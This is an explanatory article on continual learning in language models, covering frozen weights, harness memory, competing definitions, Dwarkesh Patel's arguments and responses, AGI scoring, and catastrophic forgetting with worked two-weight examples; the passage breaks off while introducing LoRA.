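# Does AI progress most need new architectures or better use of existing models and data?

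## How today's models learn and what the two sides dispute

A large language model, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, does nearly all of its learning before the public can use it. A developer trains it on an enormous body of text, tests it and releases it. After that, the model stays the same no matter how much people talk to it, until the developer replaces it with a newer version.

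Researchers disagree about how much this holds AI back. Some think the next large gains require systems that keep learning from their own work, as a person does in a new job, and several of them think such systems need a new kind of network. Others think today's models can already do far more than people get out of them, and that better information, better tools and closer ties to scientists and to communities with specialised knowledge would bring gains sooner. People on both sides often use the same words for different things.

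### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the chain affects the next. The weights start out random. Developers then feed the network text and have it guess, at each point, what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained network fills the gap more or less at random; after enough text it leans towards "right", "around" or "back". The unit is really the token, a whole word or a piece of one. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, this first stage, pretraining, drives down the quantity

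$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the token $x_t$ that actually came next. A confident wrong guess makes the sum large. After each batch of text an algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to make the sum smaller, and nudges it. Whatever the model keeps from its training text, it keeps in those weights.

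A network's architecture is its parts and how information flows between them. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, whose central operation, attention, relates each token to other tokens in the input, usually the ones before it. For each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is, turns those scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If a newsletter article names the treasurer in its first line and has "she" in its fifth, attention can connect the pronoun to the name. The weights fix the rule for computing relevance, but the proportions depend on the text, so a network can follow a new instruction without any change to its weights.

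Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and turning it into an assistant takes further training. The later stages are easy to trace in Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, because its makers published a copy from every major stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists mid-training first, which generally bridges the gap between raw text and the more specialised data that follows. Next come a stage that extends the length of input the model can handle and then supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of a small Tamil-language model, explains that fine-tuning counts errors only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write replies rather than to predict what users say.

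In the last two stages of training, Instella-MoE's developers used direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the model more likely to produce the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a judge or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the result, as with code that must pass tests. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that much ordinary work, including writing and consulting, has no such check.

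After training, developers freeze the model's weights. They save snapshots during training, and unless marked otherwise, the test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview come from the final one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, users get the same model that the testers examined. Freezing also prevents users from changing the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the news site Transformer in January 2026, noted that if every piece of feedback updated a model, bad actors could easily make it racist.

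### What happens to a correction

Suppose a housing cooperative edits its monthly newsletter with an assistant built on a released model. In March the editor corrects the assistant, telling it never to write "AGM" and to use "members' meeting" instead, because new residents don't know the abbreviation.

The correction works for the rest of that session. The model processes the draft, the instructions and the conversation so far as one text, which now includes the correction, so attention can draw on it in every later sentence. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without any change to its weights. OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The text a model can take into account at one time is its context window. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, by Transformer's estimate, so a year of newsletters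 would fit easily. But the context is lost when the editor closes the session. A new session in April starts with the same weights as in March, and "AGM" may well reappear. Praise in the chat doesn't change the weights either.

What happens in April depends on the harness, the software that controls the model's input, memory and access to tools. The newsletter's harness might open the draft, paste in the style guide at the start of each session and save the edited file. It might also search past issues for the report on last year's meeting and put the relevant passages in the context window. Fetching stored text when it is needed is called retrieval, and a chatbot does the same when it searches the web. If a long session nearly fills the window, the harness can replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

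A correction can outlast its session in the same way. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for software developers, describes how the model writes a request to create a file, for instance a note reading "members' meeting, not AGM", and the customer's own software carries out the request and stores the file. When the next session starts, a standing instruction has the model check its memory folder before doing anything else. The software then returns the note's contents, which puts the correction back in the context window without changing the model's weights.

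Consumer chatbots have equivalents. ChatGPT keeps details that users ask it to save and can draw on their earlier chats, though it does not remember every detail of those chats, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* Paying users of Anthropic's Claude can have it search their old conversations.

A correction can also reach a model's weights more slowly, through later training. OpenAI may train later models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business customers' data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The editor's correction could therefore become a tiny part of a future model's training data, too late to affect the April issue. *Agaram 2.5B* describes a similar process on a small scale. The team previewed one version publicly from 14 to 18 October 2026 and aimed each training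 run at something it had noticed in the previous model or in the preview.

The cooperative could also pay to fine-tune a model of its own. Google lets customers do this with Gemini by adding a small set of new weights on top of the frozen ones. In all these cases, though, somebody has to decide to start a training run, because doing the job does not by itself change the model.

### Two meanings of continual learning

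Writers on continual learning disagree about whether the assistant has learned anything if it gets the April issue right with the help of a note.

In the narrow sense, continual learning means that a model's weights change with experience, without the model losing its earlier abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term this way, which excludes remembered chats and retrieved documents. It gives the example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake after a user has corrected it a hundred times. A continually learning version would update its weights as users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions.

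In the broad sense, any lasting means will do. The CLE Team, the group behind the benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), covers both senses with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is whatever the harness stores (such as notes or saved procedures), $e$ is the experience available for learning, and $U$ is the rule that turns experience into an update. Continual learning in the narrow sense requires $\theta$ to change. In a frozen model only $s$ changes, and the CLE Team counts that as continual learning too, provided the aim is better later work and the system keeps its useful earlier abilities.

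Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use a still broader definition in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They sort systems by where the adaptation happens: in the context of a single session, in an external store that persists between sessions, or in the system's own parameters. They count all three, so even the correction that vanished at the end of the March session would qualify. They exclude new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning by a customer, because neither is continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. Hou and colleagues do include repeated rounds of training by the developer, and observe that for most of the field's history nobody had to choose between definitions, because researchers assumed that learning happened in a training stage and that its results were stored in the weights.

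Much of the current argument comes from mixing these senses. The claim that models cannot learn after release is true of a frozen model in the narrow sense but can be false of the same model in the broad sense. The CLE Team held the weights fixed in all 17 systems it tested, so in the narrow sense none of them was capable of continual learning, whatever its score. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. One could judge that forecast in the broad sense by improvements in memory features; OpenAI compares three generations of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Judging it in the narrow sense would mean looking for a widely used model whose weights change as people use it.

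A stored note may fall short of learning even in the broad sense, so clear definitions don't settle the whole dispute. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires retention, adaptation and transfer. For the newsletter, retention means that the assistant still follows the rule about "AGM" in November, after dozens of other instructions. Adaptation means that it drops the rule if the cooperative renames the meeting. Transfer means that it applies the lesson to new work, such as by also spelling out abbreviations in the annual report. With a note reading "members' meeting, not AGM", the assistant could easily retain the rule but fail to transfer the lesson.

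Hou and colleagues raise a separate objection about who does the learning. If the editor rewrites the style guide every month, the assistant's output improves, but the editor did the learning. They accept that a system that builds its own notes or skills from experience can learn continually in the full sense. They argue that most of today's harness engineering performs part of the function of continual learning but does not yet qualify as it.

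### New architecture is a different demand

Some of the same people ask for continual learning and for new architectures, but neither implies the other. A developer could keep training an ordinary transformer on a stream of new data. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new, and a better training method might overcome it without changing the network's design. The newsletter assistant's memory folder, which is continual learning in the broad sense, already works with an unmodified transformer.

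New designs often have nothing to do with learning after release. Instella-MoE uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for any one token and has a modified form of attention, but neither feature makes its weights change with use. Some proposals, such as Google's Titans, combine a new architecture with continual learning. In Titans, a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the main network stays frozen. The two goals still need separate evidence. A result showing that ordinary transformers can absorb new skills without forgetting old ones would be progress on continual learning, but it would weaken the case that continual learning needs a new architecture.

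### Three questions about progress

"Progress" can also mean several things here, and the best investment may differ for each.

One question is what would most improve a model's raw ability, meaning what it can do with a hard problem when given every available help. In the newsletter example, an improvement would mean a model that edits any text better from the first minute. Architecture, training data and computing power all affect raw ability.

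Another question is what would make models most useful soon. Giving a model the style guide, the back issues and permission to save the file may help more than making it more capable. If existing models could do much more than people now use them for, there is a capability overhang, and closing it requires no new model.

The last question is what human-level AI requires. This is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A newly hired human editor needs to be told something only once or twice, and after a year knows which residents will write in to complain. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. Whether an AI could match people across most jobs without learning on the job in this way is a separate question from whether it can already improve this month's issue.

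The same answer can be right for one of these questions and wrong for another. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats its subject as very important but cautions that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A language model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still reach new insights in it. Hou and colleagues rank continual learning for the leading models as the first priority on the path to AGI. This is consistent with their concession that, for now, changing only the model or only the harness can still bring sizable gains, because the ranking concerns human-level AI rather than near-term progress.

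In January 2026 the publication Transformer roughly summarized opinion on continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change in the algorithms behind language models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem was easier than it seems, as did Douglas. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that even if the lack of continual learning kept models near their current level, they would still transform the world. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought that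 Google's newest designs were probably only making models forget a little less.

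## The argument that AI must be able to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel became interested in continual learning after trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. In June 2025, he described the results on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, having spent more than a hundred hours building small tools on the models. He had asked them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him a passage at a time. These are short tasks with text inputs and outputs, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten.

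Patel complained that the models started at five out of ten, as a new human assistant might, but stayed there. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. With a model he could only reword the instructions, which never produced nearly as much improvement. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get a little more efficient with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

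Patel illustrated why better instructions can't replace practice by imagining a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the student after him. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because a player learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Patel thought that users of a frozen model are in the same position as this teacher.

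He considered some possible solutions. A company could use reinforcement learning to teach a model the job, but somebody would have to build a training environment for every subtask, which his editors had not needed. A smarter model might turn his general feedback into practice problems and train itself on those. He thought this sounded very hard and doubted it would work across different kinds of task.

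The remaining option was to build on what models already learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but its next suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it his version. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended, and he did not trust a summary to preserve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo an optimization he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the optimization.

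The saxophone and lost-optimization examples support different conclusions. A saxophonist's skill is tacit, meaning she can't fully put it into words, so no set of notes could pass it on. The reason for a code change can be stated in a sentence, and a better summary would have kept it. How much of office work resembles the saxophone is an empirical question, and Patel's essay offers only his own experience as evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, attributed the trouble with the essays to a lack of skill in using the models. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the current course of progress.

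### What Patel predicted

Patel's editing experiments led him to think that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He disagreed with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had said on his podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel pointed out that Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences.

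He also gave two dates at which he would take an even bet. He thought that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes hunting for receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He thought that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For instance, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience after six months as deeply as a human editor would.

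Patel defended his seven-year forecast for a problem he considered so hard by pointing out that GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier. He also expected AI that learns on the job to have enormous effects, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job. Such a system might become superintelligent (far more capable than people) without any further improvement in its algorithms.

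### Is the gap one of kind or of degree?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of this in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He too expected dramatic change around 2032 and doubted that today's AI could automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn at work. He guessed that people mostly notice that something went well or badly, from a colleague's comment or from the result itself, and then adjust. One could train an AI on the same two signals.

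Greenblatt thought this would currently work worse for an AI because of two weaknesses. One is self-verification, which requires a model to judge its own work accurately even when it is being trained to score well on that judgement. The other is sample efficiency, since a model learns less from each attempt than a person does. He regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own tasks, and that the obstacle was the lack of an easy product for doing it.

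Greenblatt also argued that on most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job limits models first. In software engineering, for example, the models of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours to work. Three hours leaves little time to learn a job, so he attributed the failure to models being poor at acting independently or getting confused. This is a good reply to the view that frozen weights explain every shortcoming, but it is weaker against Patel's claim about employment, which concerns what happens over months.

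A year later Patel estimated the size of the sample-efficiency gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he wrote that a person takes in an estimated 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. By those figures, a model needs between 50,000 and about a million times as much text as a person.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that size alone would close the gap. Patel tested the idea against the scaling law from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study by DeepMind. The law predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of weights $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

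$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The middle term would be zero for an infinitely large model. If a developer has balanced model size and data to get the most from a fixed computing budget, the middle term is a little smaller than the last one, so removing it lets the last term almost double without raising the error. Since $\beta$ is only about 0.28, this allows roughly a tenfold cut in data, which is far smaller than the gap of 50,000-fold or more.

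Patel inferred that people are on a different scaling curve from models. Greenblatt could still be right that the difference is one of degree, but the calculation suggests that making the same kind of model bigger will not remove it.

The gap may matter less than its size suggests. Patel acknowledged that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. In 2025, Greenblatt had similarly expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with large amounts of computing power and data, and to fully automate AI research before any system matched the best human learners.

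### Skills trained in one at a time

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. He described a supply chain of firms building practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. Patel reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is wasted effort, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into code. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to copy those examples.

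Patel's best example came from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but argued that the training would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares slides. She does a hundred small tasks a day, which change from one day to the next, and each would need its own training. Laboratories hire people to avoid having to do this for every task.

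It might be cheaper to train a skill into a model once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel agreed about common tools such as browsers, but said that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. His agreement about common tools weakens his inference from the companies' spending, because a company that expected general learning to arrive in five years would still have good reason to sell a model that can use Excel now.

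Readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site offered two other explanations. One pointed out that it took serious engineering to make Claude Code as good as it is. The reader wrote that without such tools, Patel would be saying that leading models are useless for programming, and that other occupations may just lack an equivalent. Another suggested that models might learn how to learn by practicing in enough different environments. This reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training.

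Ilya Sutskever had offered a related diagnosis a little earlier, in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, to explain why models do so well on tests and so much less well in real use. He said developers want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests when they choose what to train on. This would do little harm if models generalised as people do, because practising for a test would also improve related skills. If they generalise poorly, their scores can rise without much of their real work improving. On his account, continual learning is part of a larger problem, because a system that generalises poorly will also learn little from each day at work.

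The companies answer that broad enough training will produce broad ability. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026, Patel took that answer seriously. He wrote that researchers in language processing once had a list of supposedly fundamental problems, and that putting enough computing power into language models solved them. On this view, if a model can learn well within a session, and a session can hold six months of work, nobody needs to change the weights.

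He doubted it because progress in computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and programs, had been slow. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item is easy, but reinforcement learning also needs thousands of attempts from the same starting point, and Amazon will block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Developers can get round this by building copies of popular websites, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a young company, where an attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it. Patel argued that in such fields a learner has to get a lot out of little experience.

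In the same essay, Patel wanted experience to go back into the weights, because the record that a transformer keeps of its context grows with every token. In one model he examined, that record uses about 35 million times as much memory per token of context as the weights use per token of training data. He thought that storing experience more compactly would require some architectural changes, but that several workable ideas already existed. He did not see architecture as the basic bottleneck, and suggested that the harder part may be deciding what the model should be trained to predict after a week of work.

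Patel expects continual learning to develop gradually. In December 2025 he compared it to in-context learning, which developers were still improving years after GPT-3. He predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026 and that it would count as real progress, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He expected competitors to copy any early success quickly. He also expected diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

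### The missing abilities on other people's lists

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reached a similar view from a definition of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he identified gaps in learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, reasoning, and planning. He gave even odds of AGI within the decade.

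Hassabis wants a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and he considers it much harder to come up with an important conjecture than to prove one. Dario Amodei, who appeared with him, expected Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), still saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. The year's results fall short of Hassabis's standard, but they show that a system can do a great deal without meeting it.

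*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the gaps. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI.

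| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of memory storage cover tasks most adults do without thinking. An examiner might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday, or a balance sheet in the format it discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests, although GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score in mathematics.

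A total of 57 may understate this failure. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, yet equal weighting deducts only ten points for that. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which multiply the scores together, so a single zero brings the result close to zero. GPT-5's working memory score is 43.8 out of 100 as an ordinary average but 1.9 as a geometric mean, because it scored zero on sounds. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already warned that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile of scores.

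The score of zero also depends on what counts as memory. A chatbot that saves notes or searches old conversations could answer some of the examiner's questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such aids "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long context windows require a lot of computation and stop working for tasks that need weeks of accumulated detail, and that retrieval only fetches facts from a database. Someone who accepts the broad sense of continual learning would give partial credit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting to experience, which a developer could attach to an ordinary transformer.

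Even a perfect score for storage would not satisfy Patel, because a system can store an experience without learning from it. *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the definition, makes the same distinction. It adds that forecasters usually extend a trend, but repeated scores of zero show no trend, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion. That applies to Patel's date of 2032 too, although he described his probability distributions as very wide.

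### Can a frozen model imitate learning?

Language models get much of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. A model trained on enough records of people learning might therefore pick up the ability to learn, and then use it within its context window without changing its weights.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that no amount of imitation will teach a frozen model to do what a continual learner does. When a person or a learning program improves over a long period, it changes internally through millions of small steps. A frozen model would have to reproduce the outcome of those steps using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.

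Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which a developer trains a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a later layer's output cannot reach an earlier layer within the same pass. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. Byrnes expects the model to run out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors. A human student would learn the material in weeks or months, because each day's study changes her brain and lets her build on ideas that made no sense to her the day before.

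One commenter replied that a model can write as it thinks. Its writing goes back in at the first layer, so results from the last layer can reach the first on the next pass. A model that had grasped what a matrix is could write itself a clear explanation and build on it. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model reads with the same unchanged weights. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. They also doubted that automating AI research requires inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

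Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. He offered indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private code. Ord's observation about mathematics also fits Byrnes's account. But other explanations fit the same facts. For example, companies would pay for good data even if models learned well in context, because a model that started with the knowledge would not have to acquire it again in every session.

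Byrnes's argument concerns only models whose weights stay fixed. He would count it as real continual learning if ordinary software collected a model's experience and regularly trained the weights on it, and in the post he left open whether this could work. In the comments, he said that reinforcement learning before release, like imitation, could not teach a frozen model to learn continually. He argued that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out and let the weights change.

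### Automated research as a way round

An *AI 2027* co-author also replied to Patel, in the comments on the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, agreeing that learning on the job is hard but disputing how long it will take. The two had similar forecasts for the tax task, but the co-author gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Once AI can outperform the best programmers, the co-author argued, AI research will speed up, and an invention that people would have reached in 2032 will arrive within months. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a clumsy version of learning on the job, in which developers fine-tune a model on recent work every week and later every day, followed by a more elegant version the same year.

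In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would discover how to learn robustly from experience. He argued that people had failed to do this for most of a century, and that the automated researcher would be attempting it without a child's ability to learn.

In November 2026 he changed his mind. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* explains that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

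He had been persuaded in large part by mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of important problems through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. He thought the same qualities matter in AI research, because a developer needs a method that works more than a theory of why it works. He also cited a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as in the previous year, probably mostly because of its own use of AI.

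Patel kept his diagnosis. In August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he had repeated the saxophone analogy and said that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people by passing notes from one session to the next. In late November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems and still could not be his video editor. But he had changed his view of what AI needs in order to do research. He now thinks that a system can be a superb AI researcher even if it is a poor employee, and that its research can provide the abilities it lacks as an employee.

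This depends on AI research having results that a computer can check. Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing a measure nobody can game is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel had skipped over it. Patel answered with examples, including a model's error on text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second directly measures sample efficiency, so automated researchers could try to improve the missing ability itself. But a video game is still very different from six months in an editing job, which nobody can rerun to see which change helped.

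Weak learning could also slow AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that the first AIs to do this research will rely on a large body of human writing about transformers, and that no comparable body of writing will exist for the techniques they discover. It concludes that each step might take 50% longer, but that progress would still accelerate because the slowdown would be about the same at every stage.

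Well-informed people still disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. In late November, Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an explosion of AI-driven progress would lead to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

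## Why updating a trained model is hard, and how far current methods get

A developer can add new experience to a model's weights at any time by training it further. But the same weights produce everything else the model does, so a change that helps with one task can ruin another. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first observed it in toy networks more than 35 years ago. A model with only two weights is enough to illustrate how it happens.

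### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a network consists of a single unit that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) produce it. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). The unit outputs 1 with its present weights, so it needs more training.

The standard training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input:

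$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(\text{target} - y)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The second input is zero in task B, so $w_2$ does not change. Training raises $w_1$ until the output reaches 3, which leaves the weights at (3, 1). The unit now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2. Task B's example contains no information about task A, so nothing in the training could have prevented this.

The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, so the tasks don't conflict. Training finds these weights if it keeps going back to task A's example, a method called replay. In each row of this table, the unit trains on one example until it gets that example right.

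| Trained on | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A again | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B again | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A again | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B again | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Each round halves the error that remains on task A, so the weights approach (3, −1).

A small network can also have too few weights to fit every task. If a task C required an output of 5 for the input (0, 1), $w_2$ would have to be 5, and no pair of weights could solve all three tasks. Large language models have billions of weights and probably have capacity for more tasks. The harder problem for them is finding weights that suit both old and new tasks when the old examples are no longer available.

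The losses in language models can be broad. Hou and colleagues describe work by Luo and co-authors in which models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as further instruction training went on. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones lost more. On a benchmark called TRACE, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and the effects of safety training. A company that trained an assistant on its own paperwork could therefore make it worse at following instructions and less careful about dangerous requests.

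Some of this loss is recoverable. Zheng and co-authors, whose work Hou and colleagues also review, found that models sometimes score lower after an update because they stop applying knowledge they still have. They also found that freezing the lowest layers of the network largely prevents this.

### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

Replay, which mixes a small amount of the original text into the new training data, works at a realistic scale. Ibrahim and co-authors used it to continue training models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new collections of text. They also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at the start of the new training. According to Hou and colleagues, the models learned the new text with close to negligible losses on the old.

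Rehearsing old training data suits a developer that updates its own model every few months, but it suits an assistant that learns after every session much less well, because the material to rehearse grows with everything the model learns. Models also go through several kinds of training, so a developer who wants to preserve both general knowledge and good conversational habits has to rehearse material for both. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the old data may be unavailable. This is usually the case for a business that fine-tunes a model someone else trained. Some researchers get round this by having the model write substitute material.

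Another family of methods needs no old examples during the new training. Elastic weight consolidation, which dates from 2017, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old outputs depended on it, and $\lambda$ sets how much priority the developer gives to preserving those outputs. The two-weight unit shows the weakness of this approach. Both weights matter equally for task A, so the penalty pulls both equally toward their old values. Task B pulls only on $w_1$, which stops somewhere between 1 and 3. If the two pulls are equally strong, $w_1$ ends at 2, and the unit outputs 3 on task A and 2 on task B. Both answers are wrong, although a different setting of the weights would get both tasks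 right.

A cleverer rule would restrict the direction in which the weights change. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the answer to task A, and a unit that starts at (1, 1) and moves only in that direction can reach (3, −1). Researchers have built methods on this principle, including versions for language models. But these methods have to compute and store the protected directions, and each retained ability adds more. Even the simple penalty requires storing two extra numbers for every protected weight, its old value and its importance, which comes to 20 billion numbers for a model with 10 billion weights.

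### Adding weights instead of changing them

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. If $W$ is one of the network's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses

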